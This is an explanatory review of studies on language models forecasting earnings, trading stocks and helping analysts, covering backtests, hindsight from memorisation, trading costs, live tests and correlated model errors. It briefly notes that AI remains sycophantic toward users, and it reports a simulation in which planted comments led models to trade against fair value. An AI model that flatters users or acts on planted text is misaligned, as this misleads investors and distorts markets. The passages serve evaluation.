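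The filter failed because its scores did not measure memory. Roy and colleagues compared the models on the same prompt and tested whether the scores could identify the models whose training data covered the date. The best methods had an AUC of 0.99, but some models give higher probabilities to almost any text, and in this group they tended to be the ones with later cutoffs. After the researchers adjusted for each model's usual scores, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, which is no better than guessing.

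This result also casts doubt on the first version of Gao and colleagues' test, which measured memory with one of the same methods, based on the least probable fifth of the words in a prompt. Their later version replaced that method with the question about a company and a date. Larger models tend to memorize more than the small ones in Roy and colleagues' study, so there might be more memorized material for a filter to detect in a model like GPT-4, but the filter would still need a better method of detecting it.

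## Simulated and live portfolios

Even a forecast free of hindsight may be too weak to use on a single stock, as Alder's steel contract showed. Investors deal with this by applying weak forecasts across many stocks. Researchers have done the same with forecasts from language models, mostly in simulations on past data and occasionally in real time.

### From a forecast to a long-short portfolio

A long-short portfolio buys the stocks with the best forecasts and sells short those with the worst. To sell a stock short, an investor borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, which makes money if the price falls. If the whole market drops by 10%, the long side loses about 10% and the short side gains about as much, so the result depends mainly on whether the forecasts ranked the stocks correctly.

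The investor also has to decide how much to put into each stock. Suppose the long side holds three companies, and only Alder's stock moves.

| Company | Market value, $ million | Equal weight, % | Weight by size, % | Stock return, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Airlines | 9,000 | 33.3 | 90.1 | 0 |
| Elm Foods | 900 | 33.3 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Alder Kettles | 90 | 33.3 | 0.9 | 30 |

With equal weights the long side gains 10%, and with weights by size it gains 0.27%.

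Kim and colleagues built both kinds of portfolio from GPT-4's earnings forecasts for 1968 to 2021. The companies in their sample publish annual results by the end of March. The researchers formed each portfolio on June 30, so that prices had time to reflect the results, and held it for a year. For the small neural network and the logistic regression, they ranked stocks by the predicted probability of an earnings increase, bought the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth.

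GPT-4 had not given such a probability, so they took the companies for which it predicted a moderate or large increase and sorted them by the confidence implied by its word probabilities. They bought the stocks at the top of that list, up to a tenth of the year's sample, and chose stocks to short in the same way from the predicted decreases.

| Forecaster | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Sharpe ratio, by size | Monthly alpha, equal weights, % | Monthly alpha, by size, % |
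|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.36 | 1.47 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4, after trading costs of 0.10% | 2.84 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Neural network | 2.54 | 1.79 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 2.05 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The alphas are adjusted for the five Fama-French factors and for momentum, the tendency of stocks that have risen recently to keep rising. Part of GPT-4's return came from favoring profitable companies, which investors can do without a language model. Adding the profitability factor to the regression lowered the equally weighted alpha from 1.29% to 0.97% a month.

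### Profits in stocks that are hard to trade

GPT-4 beats the network only when the portfolio gives small and large companies equal weight. Weighting by size cuts GPT-4's Sharpe ratio by more than half and puts the network ahead. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-4 can find value in smaller stocks, which fits their finding that the network's errors rose more at small companies. But simulated profits are also hardest to achieve in practice with small stocks. A fund spreading $300 million equally over the three companies above would need to buy $100 million of stock in Alder, which is worth only $90 million in total.

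The sample includes companies with share prices just above $1. Suppose such a stock is quoted at $1.15 for sellers and $1.25 for buyers. Buying it and selling it again costs 10 cents a share, or 8% of the purchase price, while the study's allowance of 0.10% per trade would come to a fraction of a cent. US exchanges priced most shares in eighths of a dollar for much of the period, so spreads this wide were common on cheap stocks. Shorting these stocks is harder still, because an investor has to find a lender for the shares and pay a fee to borrow them. Repeating the test with a minimum price of $5, or without the smallest fifth of companies, would show how much of the 3.36 depends on such stocks.

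Other results in the field have the same weakness. Zhang and Zhang, who write from a hedge fund's perspective, describe a GPT model trained on sequences of past daily returns. Its equally weighted portfolio earned an average of 119% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 6.5, but they warn that practical constraints would limit such performance. *CLQT* (2026) cites an audit by Xia and colleagues of 77 studies of trading by language models. The audit looked closely at 19 studies in which the model trades repeatedly and sees the results, and only one of these reported an explicit model of trading costs.

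### How many years a Sharpe ratio needs

A good Sharpe ratio over a short period may be luck. If a strategy's returns are independent from year to year, the t-statistic of its average return is approximately

t = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years).

Take a strategy that earns 4% a year above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 8%, so that its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. After one year, the uncertainty in its average return is 8 points, twice the return itself. To reach the usual threshold of t = 1.96, it needs

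(1.96 / 0.5)² = 15.4 years.

Even after 15.4 years, a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is 0.5 has only an even chance of passing, because half the time its measured ratio will be below the true one. An 80% chance of passing takes about 31 years. If the true Sharpe ratio is 1, an even chance takes 3.8 years.

By this formula, Kim and colleagues' portfolios should have enormous t-statistics, since they cover 54 years. The network's equally weighted Sharpe ratio of 2.54 implies a t-statistic of about 19 for its average return. Yet the t-statistic of its alpha is only 1.89, and the two are very hard to reconcile. An alpha of 0.60% a month with t = 1.89 has a standard error of 0.32%. Over 648 months, that implies monthly volatility of at least

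0.32% × √648 = 8.1%,

or 28% a year. A portfolio that volatile with a Sharpe ratio of 2.54 would have earned about 71% a year. The alpha accounts for only 7 points of that, so exposure to ordinary return factors would have to supply the other 64, which is not believable.

The trading costs are also odd. The alpha of GPT-4's size-weighted portfolio has a t-statistic of 2.43, which by the same reasoning implies volatility of at least 13% a year. To lower the portfolio's Sharpe ratio by 0.52, costs would have to reduce its return by about 7 percentage points a year. But replacing every stock on the long and short sides once a year, at 0.10% for each purchase or sale, would cost only 0.4%.

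The Sharpe ratios are the likelier error, because the alphas are of an ordinary size. If the alphas and their t-statistics are right, GPT-4's size-weighted portfolio had a yearly ratio of alpha to risk of

2.43 / √54 = 0.33,

which would be a respectable result but not a sensational one.

Nobody could have earned these returns in any case, because the version of GPT-4 used to choose the stocks for 1968 came out in 2024. If investors had been able to use it in the 1970s, they would have bought the same stocks and pushed up the prices until much of the profit was gone. The model was also trained on decades of finance research on which kinds of company had high stock returns, much of it based on the same period. Removing names and dates from the accounts does not remove this hindsight. The backtest can show that the forecasts contained information that prices did not yet reflect, but not what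 a fund using GPT-4 would have made then or could make now.

### Longer periods and more stocks

Most tests of trading agents, which are language models that decide when to buy and sell, are too short. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier systems that were tested over periods of three months to two years, several of them on fewer than ten stocks. Tesla and Amazon were popular choices, partly because their shares had already done extremely well.

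The researchers built a testing system called FINSABER and used it on two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent. They first repeated FinMem's test over its original period, October 2022 to April 2023, with two OpenAI models from 2024.

| Stock | Buy and hold, % | FinMem as first reported, % | FinMem with GPT-4o, % | FinMem with GPT-4o-mini, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5 | 61.8 | 5.3 | 19.9 |
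| Netflix | 43.1 | 36.4 | 16.2 | 32.5 |
| Amazon | −13.3 | 4.9 | −20.1 | 2.8 |
| Microsoft | 21.2 | 23.3 | 12.8 | −7.1 |

The average return over the four stocks was 31.6% in the original report, 3.6% with GPT-4o and 12.0% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Holding the stocks returned 7.6%. The result is mostly noise, because it changed so much with the underlying model and the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

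They then extended the test to 2004 through 2023 and chose stocks from companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later failed or left the market. In one version, they picked five stocks at random for each period, and in another, stocks that had recently performed well.

| Stocks | Strategy | Annual return, % | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Buy and hold | 6.7 | 0.32 |
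| Random | FinMem | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Random | FinAgent | 4.5 | 0.09 |
| Recent winners | Buy and hold | 9.9 | 0.38 |
| Recent winners | FinMem | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| Recent winners | FinAgent | 14.0 | 0.10 |

FinAgent's 14.0% return on recent winners is the only case here in which an agent earned more than buy and hold, and its Sharpe ratio was much lower. The agents decide each day whether to own a stock or hold cash, so part of their shortfall is expected in a rising market. Alpha corrects for this lower market exposure, and neither agent's alpha was statistically significant in the settings where Li and colleagues estimated it. GPT-4o's training data probably covered many of these price moves, which should have helped the agents.

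The researchers also conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. They have little evidence for falling markets, because they count a year as a bear market only if the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%, and only 2008 qualifies in this period. Both agents also run on models that are now two years old, so the test is better evidence of how researchers had been evaluating agents than of what agents in late 2026 can do.

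### Ten models on masked Chinese stocks

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested newer models and guarded more carefully against hindsight. The team, from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, had ten models trade the stocks in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 10, 2026. Each model started with one million yuan, could not sell short, and paid trading costs of 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales. Its orders went through at the next day's opening price.

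The models saw only past prices, trading volumes and measures computed from them, with no accounts or news. The researchers replaced company names with labels such as "asset_0006" and dates with day numbers. When they asked the same ten models to identify the stocks from the masked data, none gave the right stock as its first guess in more than 3% of cases. When real stock codes were visible, one model justified a purchase by calling the company a leading liquor maker, which it could not have learned from prices.

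The researchers ran each model several times and reported the median return. They used a daily regression across all the stocks to split the returns into three parts. The market part is the return common to all the stocks. The style part comes from nine return factors, such as momentum and volatility. The remainder, called selection alpha, is the part that could reflect skill in choosing stocks.

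| Model | Median return, % | Sharpe ratio | Market part, points | Style part, points | Selection alpha, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 85.3 | 1.13 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 0.98 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 0.98 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 0.29 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2 | −0.34 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |
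| CSI 300 index | 36.9 | – | – | – | – |

The three parts do not add up to the median return because they are averages over the runs and leave out compounding.

Five of the ten models beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection alpha even slightly above zero. Qwen's 85.3% return came from owning stocks in a rising market and favoring investment styles that did well. The models tended to choose volatile stocks that had recently risen. Klement (2026) states the study's conclusion in his title, *AI cannot pick stocks*, but describes the 27-month test as lasting 16 months.

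Some of the negative alpha is trading cost, because the published components add up to returns after costs and alpha is the remainder. Gemini's purchases and sales totaled about 101 times the value of its portfolio each year. At an average cost of 0.10%, that is about 22 points over the whole period, more than half of its alpha of −38.5. Claude's costs were about 7 points by the same calculation, so its choices added something before costs. The weak models lost money both by trading too much and by choosing badly.

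Zhu and colleagues do not publish the spread across runs for this period, but the medians and averages they report give some indication of it. For Qwen, the two agree after adjusting for compounding. GPT-5.5's median return of 61.3% corresponds to about 55% without compounding, but its average was 36.9%. If there were three runs, the number the paper mentions for this period, the lowest must have earned little or nothing, so an investor who used GPT-5.5 once could have had that result or the median return.

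The period is also too short to rank the models. Even for Qwen, the best of the ten models, the average annual lead over the index was only 0.48 times its annual standard deviation, which gives a t-statistic of about 0.7 over 2.2 years. Much of the gain came from a few strong months. The index rose 24% between early September and mid-November 2024. Across ten separate test periods of about two months each, GPT-5.5 had a median return of −1.4%.

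Small trained models did better on the same data. The researchers trained 18 of them on earlier years, and 14 beat the index. The best returned 86.6%, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02. But the researchers did not publish selection alphas for these models, and the models' returns may also have come from investment style. The test also used only prices, so it can't show whether a language model can choose stocks by reading financial statements.

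### Forecasts that get worse toward the present

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* tests forecasts of individual returns instead of portfolios. The models could look up prices and news from before the decision date and then had to predict a stock's return over a period of between one and 126 trading days. A forecast in the wrong direction scores zero. For a forecast p in the right direction and an actual return y,

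score = 100 × 2 × min(|p|, |y|) / (|p| + |y|).

Predicting 3% when the stock rises 5% therefore scores 75.

The test had three periods: May to September 2025, October 2025 to February 2026, and March to June 2026. The leading general-purpose models lost about 15 to 45 points from the first period to the last, while a simple momentum rule stayed near 42. The first column below is calculated from the published scores for all three periods and for the last one.

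| Forecaster | First two periods, selected cases | Last period, selected cases | Last period, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64 | 28.1 | 19.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 54 | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 49 | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| Momentum rule | 42 | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| Trained 30-billion-weight model | 55 | 54.2 | 35.2 |

Memory may explain why the three general-purpose models' scores fell. They came out between June and August 2026, after many of the outcomes in the earlier periods were known. GLM-5.3 was the last to appear, and it had both the highest early score and the steepest fall. The trained model's scores hardly changed. It started from Qwen3, which came out before the first test date, so it could not have remembered any of the outcomes. The last period is therefore the fairest comparison, and the trained model's lead was largest there, although it was well behind GLM-5.3 in the first two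 periods.

The selected cases make every forecaster look better than it is. The researchers kept a case only if the evidence available at the time supported what the stock did next, so they had to know the outcome to make the selection. In the last period, 130 of 412 cases met this condition. On all 412, every general-purpose model scored below the momentum rule.

A score in the twenties may not reflect any skill. When the researchers shuffled their smaller trained model's forecasts among selected cases with the same time horizon, so that most forecasts were paired with the wrong stock, the score was still 28.3. The trained 30-billion-weight model scored 35.2 on all cases, which is higher, but not by a wide margin.

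The score also penalizes general-purpose models for underestimating price moves, which may not matter to an investor. A model whose forecasts were all half the correct size would still rank the stocks perfectly, and a long-short portfolio can be built from the ranking alone. On the selected cases from all three periods, GLM-5.3 predicted the direction correctly 81.6% of the time and the trained model 78.3%, although GLM-5.3's figure may be partly due to memorization. The study reports no portfolio returns, so it doesn't show whether the trained model's forecasts would have made money after costs.

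### Ten months in real time

For *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, two researchers at Spain's securities regulator asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 stocks in Spain's IBEX 35 index every month from April 2025 to January 2026, using whichever version was current that month. They recorded each month's forecasts before the returns existed, so the models could not have memorized the returns. For each service, they simulated buying the five stocks with the highest scores and selling short the five with the lowest, in equal amounts.

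The scores were obtained in three ways. The first used a simple prompt to ask which stocks would beat the market over the next month. The second used a structured prompt that listed twelve measures, such as the price-earnings ratio and recent price momentum, and the weight to give each group of measures. In the third, a person reviewed the answers to the structured prompt and had the model correct errors such as bad arithmetic and outdated figures.

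| Prompt | Average monthly return above the index, % | Average t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Structured | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| Structured, with human correction | 3.04 | 2.45 |

The simple prompt, which is closest to what an ordinary investor might type, did no better than the index in any statistically meaningful way. The other returns are remarkable, but ten months is a very short record. With human correction, the average monthly return above the index was 0.68 times its standard deviation. After ten months, that ratio has a standard error of about

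1 / √10 = 0.32,

so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 1.3.

It is also unclear how much the language models contributed. The structured prompt gives complete instructions for scoring stocks, and several of the criteria, such as low valuation and momentum, are well-known return factors. Someone with a spreadsheet and a data subscription could follow the same instructions, but the researchers did not test this, nor did they adjust the returns for factor exposure. They also compared the long-short portfolios with the index. The excess return is hard to interpret because a portfolio with equal long and short sides should have little exposure to the market.

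Human correction may have introduced some hindsight. The researchers ran the first two prompts on the first trading day of the month, but the corrections could take longer. The corrections used only information from before the cutoff, but the person deciding which answers looked wrong might already have seen how the stocks were doing. Correction also raised returns without making the models more accurate across all 35 stocks. They were right about which stocks would beat the index 57.1% of the time with correction and 57.9% without it.

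The researchers also gave the models each company's regulatory filings from the previous month, and averaged the resulting score with the one from the prompt. They conclude that filings improve the forecasts, except those of DeepSeek, which often failed to read long documents in full. But Gemini's free version could not accept attachments, so their table compares four services without filings to three with them. The published figures for each service make it possible to compare the same three services with and without filings.

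| Prompt | Three services, without filings, % | Three services, with filings, % | Without DeepSeek, no filings, % | Without DeepSeek, with filings, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Structured | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| With human correction | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Filings clearly raised the monthly return only with the simple prompt. With human correction, they lowered it, even with DeepSeek excluded. Ten months is too short for any of these differences to mean much, and excluding DeepSeek after seeing its results favors the filings. Still, it makes sense that filings would help most when the model has no other guidance about what to look at.

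Live tests are also weak evidence because nobody can repeat them. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out that language models can make drastically different trades from one run to the next, even at settings meant to remove randomness, so a single live run is unreliable. It also cites DeepFund, an earlier live test in which even leading models lost money. Running each model many times on the same day would at least separate this randomness from market luck, and would be easy compared with waiting another 15 years.

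## How analysts use these tools and how reliable the output is

In most of the tests described so far, a language model made the forecast, but at a broker an analyst still makes it and uses AI to find data, draw charts and draft text. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) cites a survey by Christ and colleagues in which 58% of professional analysts were reluctant to use generative AI in their research, and only 9% reported that it made their forecasts more accurate.

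### What changed when FactSet added AI

FactSet sells financial data to brokers and investors. On December 14, 2023, it launched Mercury, an AI tool that lets users query FactSet's databases in ordinary language and create charts and presentations. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost, so many analysts gained access on a date they had not chosen. Xue and colleagues used the launch as a natural experiment.

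Their data cover 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokers from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers compared reports that cited FactSet as a source with reports that did not, and calculated

effect = change in FactSet reports after the launch − change in other reports.

The analysis controlled for lasting differences between analysts, events that affected one company or broker in a given year, and anything that affected all reports on the same day. GPT-4o-mini counted the sources, topics and methods in each report.

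| Measure | Effect on reports that cited FactSet |
|---|---|
| Distinct sources of information | +26% |
| Topics covered | +24% |
| Analytical methods | +21% |
| Forecast accuracy relative to other analysts | −0.157 standard deviations |
| Abnormal trading volume around the report | −21% |

The FactSet reports also became more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. They were richer and faster, but their forecasts were worse. The accuracy measure is

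accuracy = (median error of recent forecasts − analyst's own error) / standard deviation of recent errors,

where the recent forecasts are those that all analysts made for the company in the previous 90 days. If the median error for Alder is 20 cents, the standard deviation is 10 cents and an analyst misses by 16 cents, the score is 0.4. The sample average was 0.435, perhaps because newer forecasts use newer information. A drop of 0.157 would remove about a third of that lead. At Alder, it would add 1.6 cents to the analyst's error.

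Forecast accuracy fell mainly among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. It changed little for the others. Xue and colleagues conclude that the tool gave busy analysts more information than they had time to check and reconcile. After the launch, FactSet reports contained a more contradictory mix of good and bad signs about earnings, and reports with such a mix tended to have less accurate forecasts.

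Another possible explanation is that the AI supplied worse information. To test this, the researchers trained a random forest to predict EPS from the signals in the reports, the company's accounts and the recent consensus. Its accuracy did not fall after the launch, but this is weak evidence that the information was as good as before, because a model given the consensus can predict well without using the reports' signals. The good and bad signs in FactSet reports also predicted later earnings changes about as well after the launch as before, which is stronger evidence.

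The study's main weakness is that Xue and colleagues could not see who used Mercury. An analyst who cites FactSet may only have looked up a share price. By the end of its 2024 fiscal year, FactSet's preview program for AI products had just over 50 clients, so many of the reports may not have involved FactSet's AI. Some analysts in the comparison group probably used ChatGPT.

The researchers argue that both problems make their estimates too small. That would be true if the mistakes were random, but the share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. If analysts began to cite FactSet more in complicated cases, the reports citing it would become richer and less accurate even without AI. Two checks make this less likely. The results were similar when the researchers classified whole brokers or analysts as FactSet users and left out those who switched, and reports that cited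 other data vendors showed no such changes.

In *The upside of AI for investment analysis*, Klement (2026) describes the gains in content and speed and concludes that AI improves investment analysis. He leaves out the fall in accuracy, which matters most to anyone who relies on the forecasts.

Bertomeu and colleagues, however, studied Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT and found that access to AI improved analysts' accuracy, so this result does not show that AI generally makes analysts worse. Xue and colleagues, who contrast the two studies, suggest that ChatGPT saved Italian analysts time on routine work, whereas Mercury gave its users more to read.

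### When analysts add to a model

Before LLM analysts, the best evidence on combining people and machines was *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Its system, built from regressions, decision trees and a small neural network for time series, predicted share prices 12 months ahead from accounts, company disclosures, and industry and economic data. The researchers compared these predictions with analysts' target prices from 2001 to 2018.

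The system was closer to the actual price than analysts were in 55.9% of cases. When the researchers removed the predictable bias from analysts' target prices, analysts were closer in 48.2% of cases, up from about 44%. Roughly two thirds of the system's advantage therefore came from avoiding biases that a simple correction could also remove.

Analysts did relatively well on small companies, companies close to financial distress, and companies whose value lies in intangible assets such as patents and brands. The machine did better where there was a lot of public information to process. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that analysts lost less accuracy than GPT-4 on small and loss-making companies.

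When Cao and colleagues added analysts' forecasts to the machine's inputs, the combined system beat the machine alone in 55.8% of cases. It also avoided 76.3% of the analysts' extreme errors and 32.2% of the machine's. The published version, *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), also reports that human input adds significant value and substantially reduces extreme errors.

In this combination, a program decided how much weight to give the analyst's forecast. An analyst who receives a machine's forecast and decides how to use it may do worse, especially on a busy day. Cao and colleagues have some indirect evidence on this. After outside firms began selling data such as satellite images of store parking lots, analysts' forecasts for the companies covered by the data improved relative to the machine's. The improvement came mainly from analysts at brokers that had hired people with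 AI skills.

### Extracting, calculating and judging

By early 2026, AI could pass all three levels of the demanding exam for Chartered Financial Analysts, according to CFA Institute's *Where AI Ends and Investment Judgment Begins* (2026). But exam questions supply the relevant figures and have a correct answer, whereas an analyst has to find the figures in a long report, calculate with them and judge what they mean for the company. Kanokogi (2026), in *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*, warns that AI remains sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with the user. Such a model is a poor check on an analyst's enthusiasm for a company.

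A model can find a fact and still not use it. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) tested whether a particular disclosure in a full annual report affected a model's investment recommendation. When the model read the whole report and answered directly, the disclosure moved its recommendation score by −0.004, which is practically nothing. When the model first had to extract the relevant passage, the effect was 0.043. Having it take notes on each section did not help. But extracting first requires the user to know what to ask for, and an analyst who knew to ask about Alder's warehouse would probably have found the charge anyway.

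Calculations can go wrong even when the arithmetic is right. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, the live test on Spanish stocks, found recurring problems, including misunderstood financial concepts, outdated or invented figures, and mistakes carried from one step to the next. For example, a model might divide Alder's share price of $45 by its GAAP EPS of $2.00 to get a price-earnings ratio of 22.5, then compare that with other companies' ratios based on street earnings. Alder would look expensive, but its ratio on street EPS of $2.60 is only 17.3. The same error would occur in a spreadsheet if someone entered the wrong EPS figure.

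Judgments are harder to score, but researchers can at least test whether a model reaches the same judgment from a summary as from the original text. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using quarterly reports and earnings calls from large US companies in fiscal 2025. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, classified each company's outlook as bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the original text and again from a summary about 4% as long.

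| Text for the second decision | Decisions changed, quarterly reports, % | Decisions changed, earnings calls, % |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5 | 24.9 |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, told to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| Better of two models' summaries, after a check against the original | 19.5 | 19.9 |

Simple summaries of the quarterly reports changed almost a third of the decisions. One reason was that the summaries left out context, such as caveats and comparisons, which made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back, 37% of the changed decisions returned to the original one, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts. The study does not test whether the original decisions were right about the stocks, so it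 does not show how much money the changes would cost.

This makes AI-written research difficult to check. "Alder's net income was $4 million" is true, but misleading if the summary omits the $1.5 million warehouse charge. A reviewer who verifies every sentence would still miss the omission. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) notes that production systems for drafting research from filings and earnings calls still rely on a person to recheck everything. Its example is Anthropic's "Earnings Reviewer", an agent that updates a financial model and drafts a note. Full rechecking uses up some of the time the tool saves, and the FactSet results suggest that busy analysts may not have that time.

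Lozovoy (2026), in *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process*, recommends traceable sources, clear rules and marking missing information. Such marking could help with omitted caveats, which a link to the source cannot do alone. The researchers at Spain's securities regulator also call for robust safeguards and validation, but their paper is staff research, not a rule for firms that publish AI-written reports.

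### The same answer fifty times

A language model may give different answers to the same question. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens in finance and accounting. They ran each task 50 times over 50 days and collected more than 3.4 million outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The table uses Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that measures agreement among many runs.

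| Task | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a sentence is about the future | Kappa above 0.93 |
| Classifying the tone of financial texts | Kappa above 0.94 |
| Sorting Federal Reserve statements into several categories | Kappa 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Writing summaries and answers | Very similar meaning, but average variation of 8% to 15% in length |
| Forecasting earnings | Large variation with the older models, less with GPT-4o |

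Newer models were not always more consistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, sorted the Federal Reserve statements more consistently than GPT-4o-mini. Taking the majority answer from three to five runs removed much of the variation. For GPT-4o-mini, it raised the average share of runs that gave the most common answer from about 82% to 91%.

More runs do not correct an error that the model makes every time. If the runs are independent, the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of

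bias² + variance / n.

Suppose Alder's GAAP EPS will rebound to $2.60 now that the warehouse charge is over. A model that overlooks the charge forecasts $2.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cents between runs. A single forecast has a typical error of

√(0.50² + 0.10²) = $0.510.

Averaging five runs reduces it to $0.502. The forecasts become more stable but hardly more accurate.

Stable answers can also hide uncertainty. In Wang and Wang's study, even when human experts disagreed about a sentence's tone, the models' repeated answers matched 96.8% to 98.3% of the time. An investor who asks again and gets the same answer therefore learns almost nothing about whether other readings are reasonable.

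Wang and Wang also consider the risk that researchers will run a model many times and publish only the most favorable result. They judge this risk to be low for most finance and accounting tasks. That seems fair for labeling texts, but much less so for trading agents, whose decisions can change drastically between runs.

### Tone, momentum and the earnings surprise

A model can also be consistently influenced by the wrong part of a text. Khaybullina (2026) tested this in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* with invented earnings announcements. If Alder were one of the companies, its actual EPS might be $2.80 in every version, while the consensus would be $2.38 in one and $3.22 in another, making the same result a large positive surprise or a large negative one. Khaybullina separately reversed the stock's return over the previous 20 days (its momentum)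 and the tone of the commentary, which the prompt described as opinion with no new facts.

She asked six small models whether the next day's return would be better or worse than the market's. The middle columns show how many percentage points each change from negative to positive moved the model's score for "better". The last column shows how often the model correctly identified whether earnings had beaten or missed the consensus when asked directly.

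| Model | Weights, billion | Momentum | Tone | Surprise | Beat or miss identified, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 | 1.24 | 4.02 | −0.15 | 55.2 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.22 | −0.10 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 16.55 | 30.39 | −0.19 | 63.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 | 6.27 | 6.46 | −0.08 | 51.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.82 | 20.77 | 45.01 | 6.57 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.61 | 10.65 | 9.84 | 86.80 | 95.8 |

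Tone and momentum each moved the forecast more than the surprise did in five of the six models, but the effect of tone on TinyLlama's forecast was too small to distinguish from zero. The four smallest models could barely distinguish a beat from a miss, which may be why the surprise had little effect on their forecasts. Phi-3.5-mini usually identified the surprise correctly, but tone still had almost seven times as much effect on its forecast.

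These are small models from 2024, and the largest of them responded mainly to the surprise, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. They also do not show that using momentum is a mistake, since past returns can help predict future ones and the experiment had no real returns to check against. Anyone buying a forecasting tool could still use the method to test how much wording affects the tool's forecasts, by rewriting a few announcements in a gloomier tone without changing any facts.

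### Shared errors

If thousands of investors use similar models, their mistakes may not cancel out. Klement (2026) discussed this risk in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, published the day after his favorable post. He drew on *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a study by Ross, So and colleagues (2026). The researchers gave seven language models 64 scenarios about a stock and asked how much they would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each answer that the gap between the stock's price and its fair value could explain, and measured how similar the remaining parts were.

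If those remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the average over N models has a variance of

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a lower limit of 0.010 however many models are averaged. By this measure, averaging a hundred models is about as good as averaging two independent ones. Klement describes the limit as applying to adding stocks to a portfolio, but Ross and colleagues calculated it for adding models.

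More capable models behaved more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. This finding rests on 21 pairs among only seven models, so the pairs are not independent. Shared responses are also not necessarily errors, because the scenarios varied momentum, volatility and analysts' views as well as the price gap, and sensible traders might react to those in the same way.

The researchers then simulated a market for one stock, with language models trading alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As the share of language models increased, the price stayed closer to fair value. The result reversed when every model read the same eight comments claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the pricing error was then five to seven times its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time after reading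 these comments, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

This was an extreme test, because the comments all agreed and told the models to trade on the lower estimate. But investors who rely on the same data service could receive the same false figure. Xue and colleagues note that Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, warned in 2024 about the concentration of AI vendors in finance.

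Forecasts show a similar overlap. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study of a prediction market in which ten language-model forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-4 and Gemini were both wrong in roughly 37% of cases. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been

0.3895 × 0.4085 = 15.9%.

Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because the same unexpected events cause errors in every forecast. Evidence on whether the models would copy other investors is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did, and another study in which models copied analysts' ratings when the prompt included them. None of the studies it reviews measured herding by AI agents in live markets.

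### A checklist for forecasting claims

Suppose a vendor called Lantern says its AI system predicts the direction of next year's earnings with 68% accuracy, compared with 57% for analysts. Lantern tested the system on 2,000 sets of accounts and reports that a long-short portfolio based on the forecasts earned 6% a year above the risk-free rate. Six checks, with invented results, illustrate how much of Lantern's claim might be justified.

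1. Find the base rate. Earnings rose in 62% of Lantern's cases, so the system's lead over always predicting an increase is only six points.

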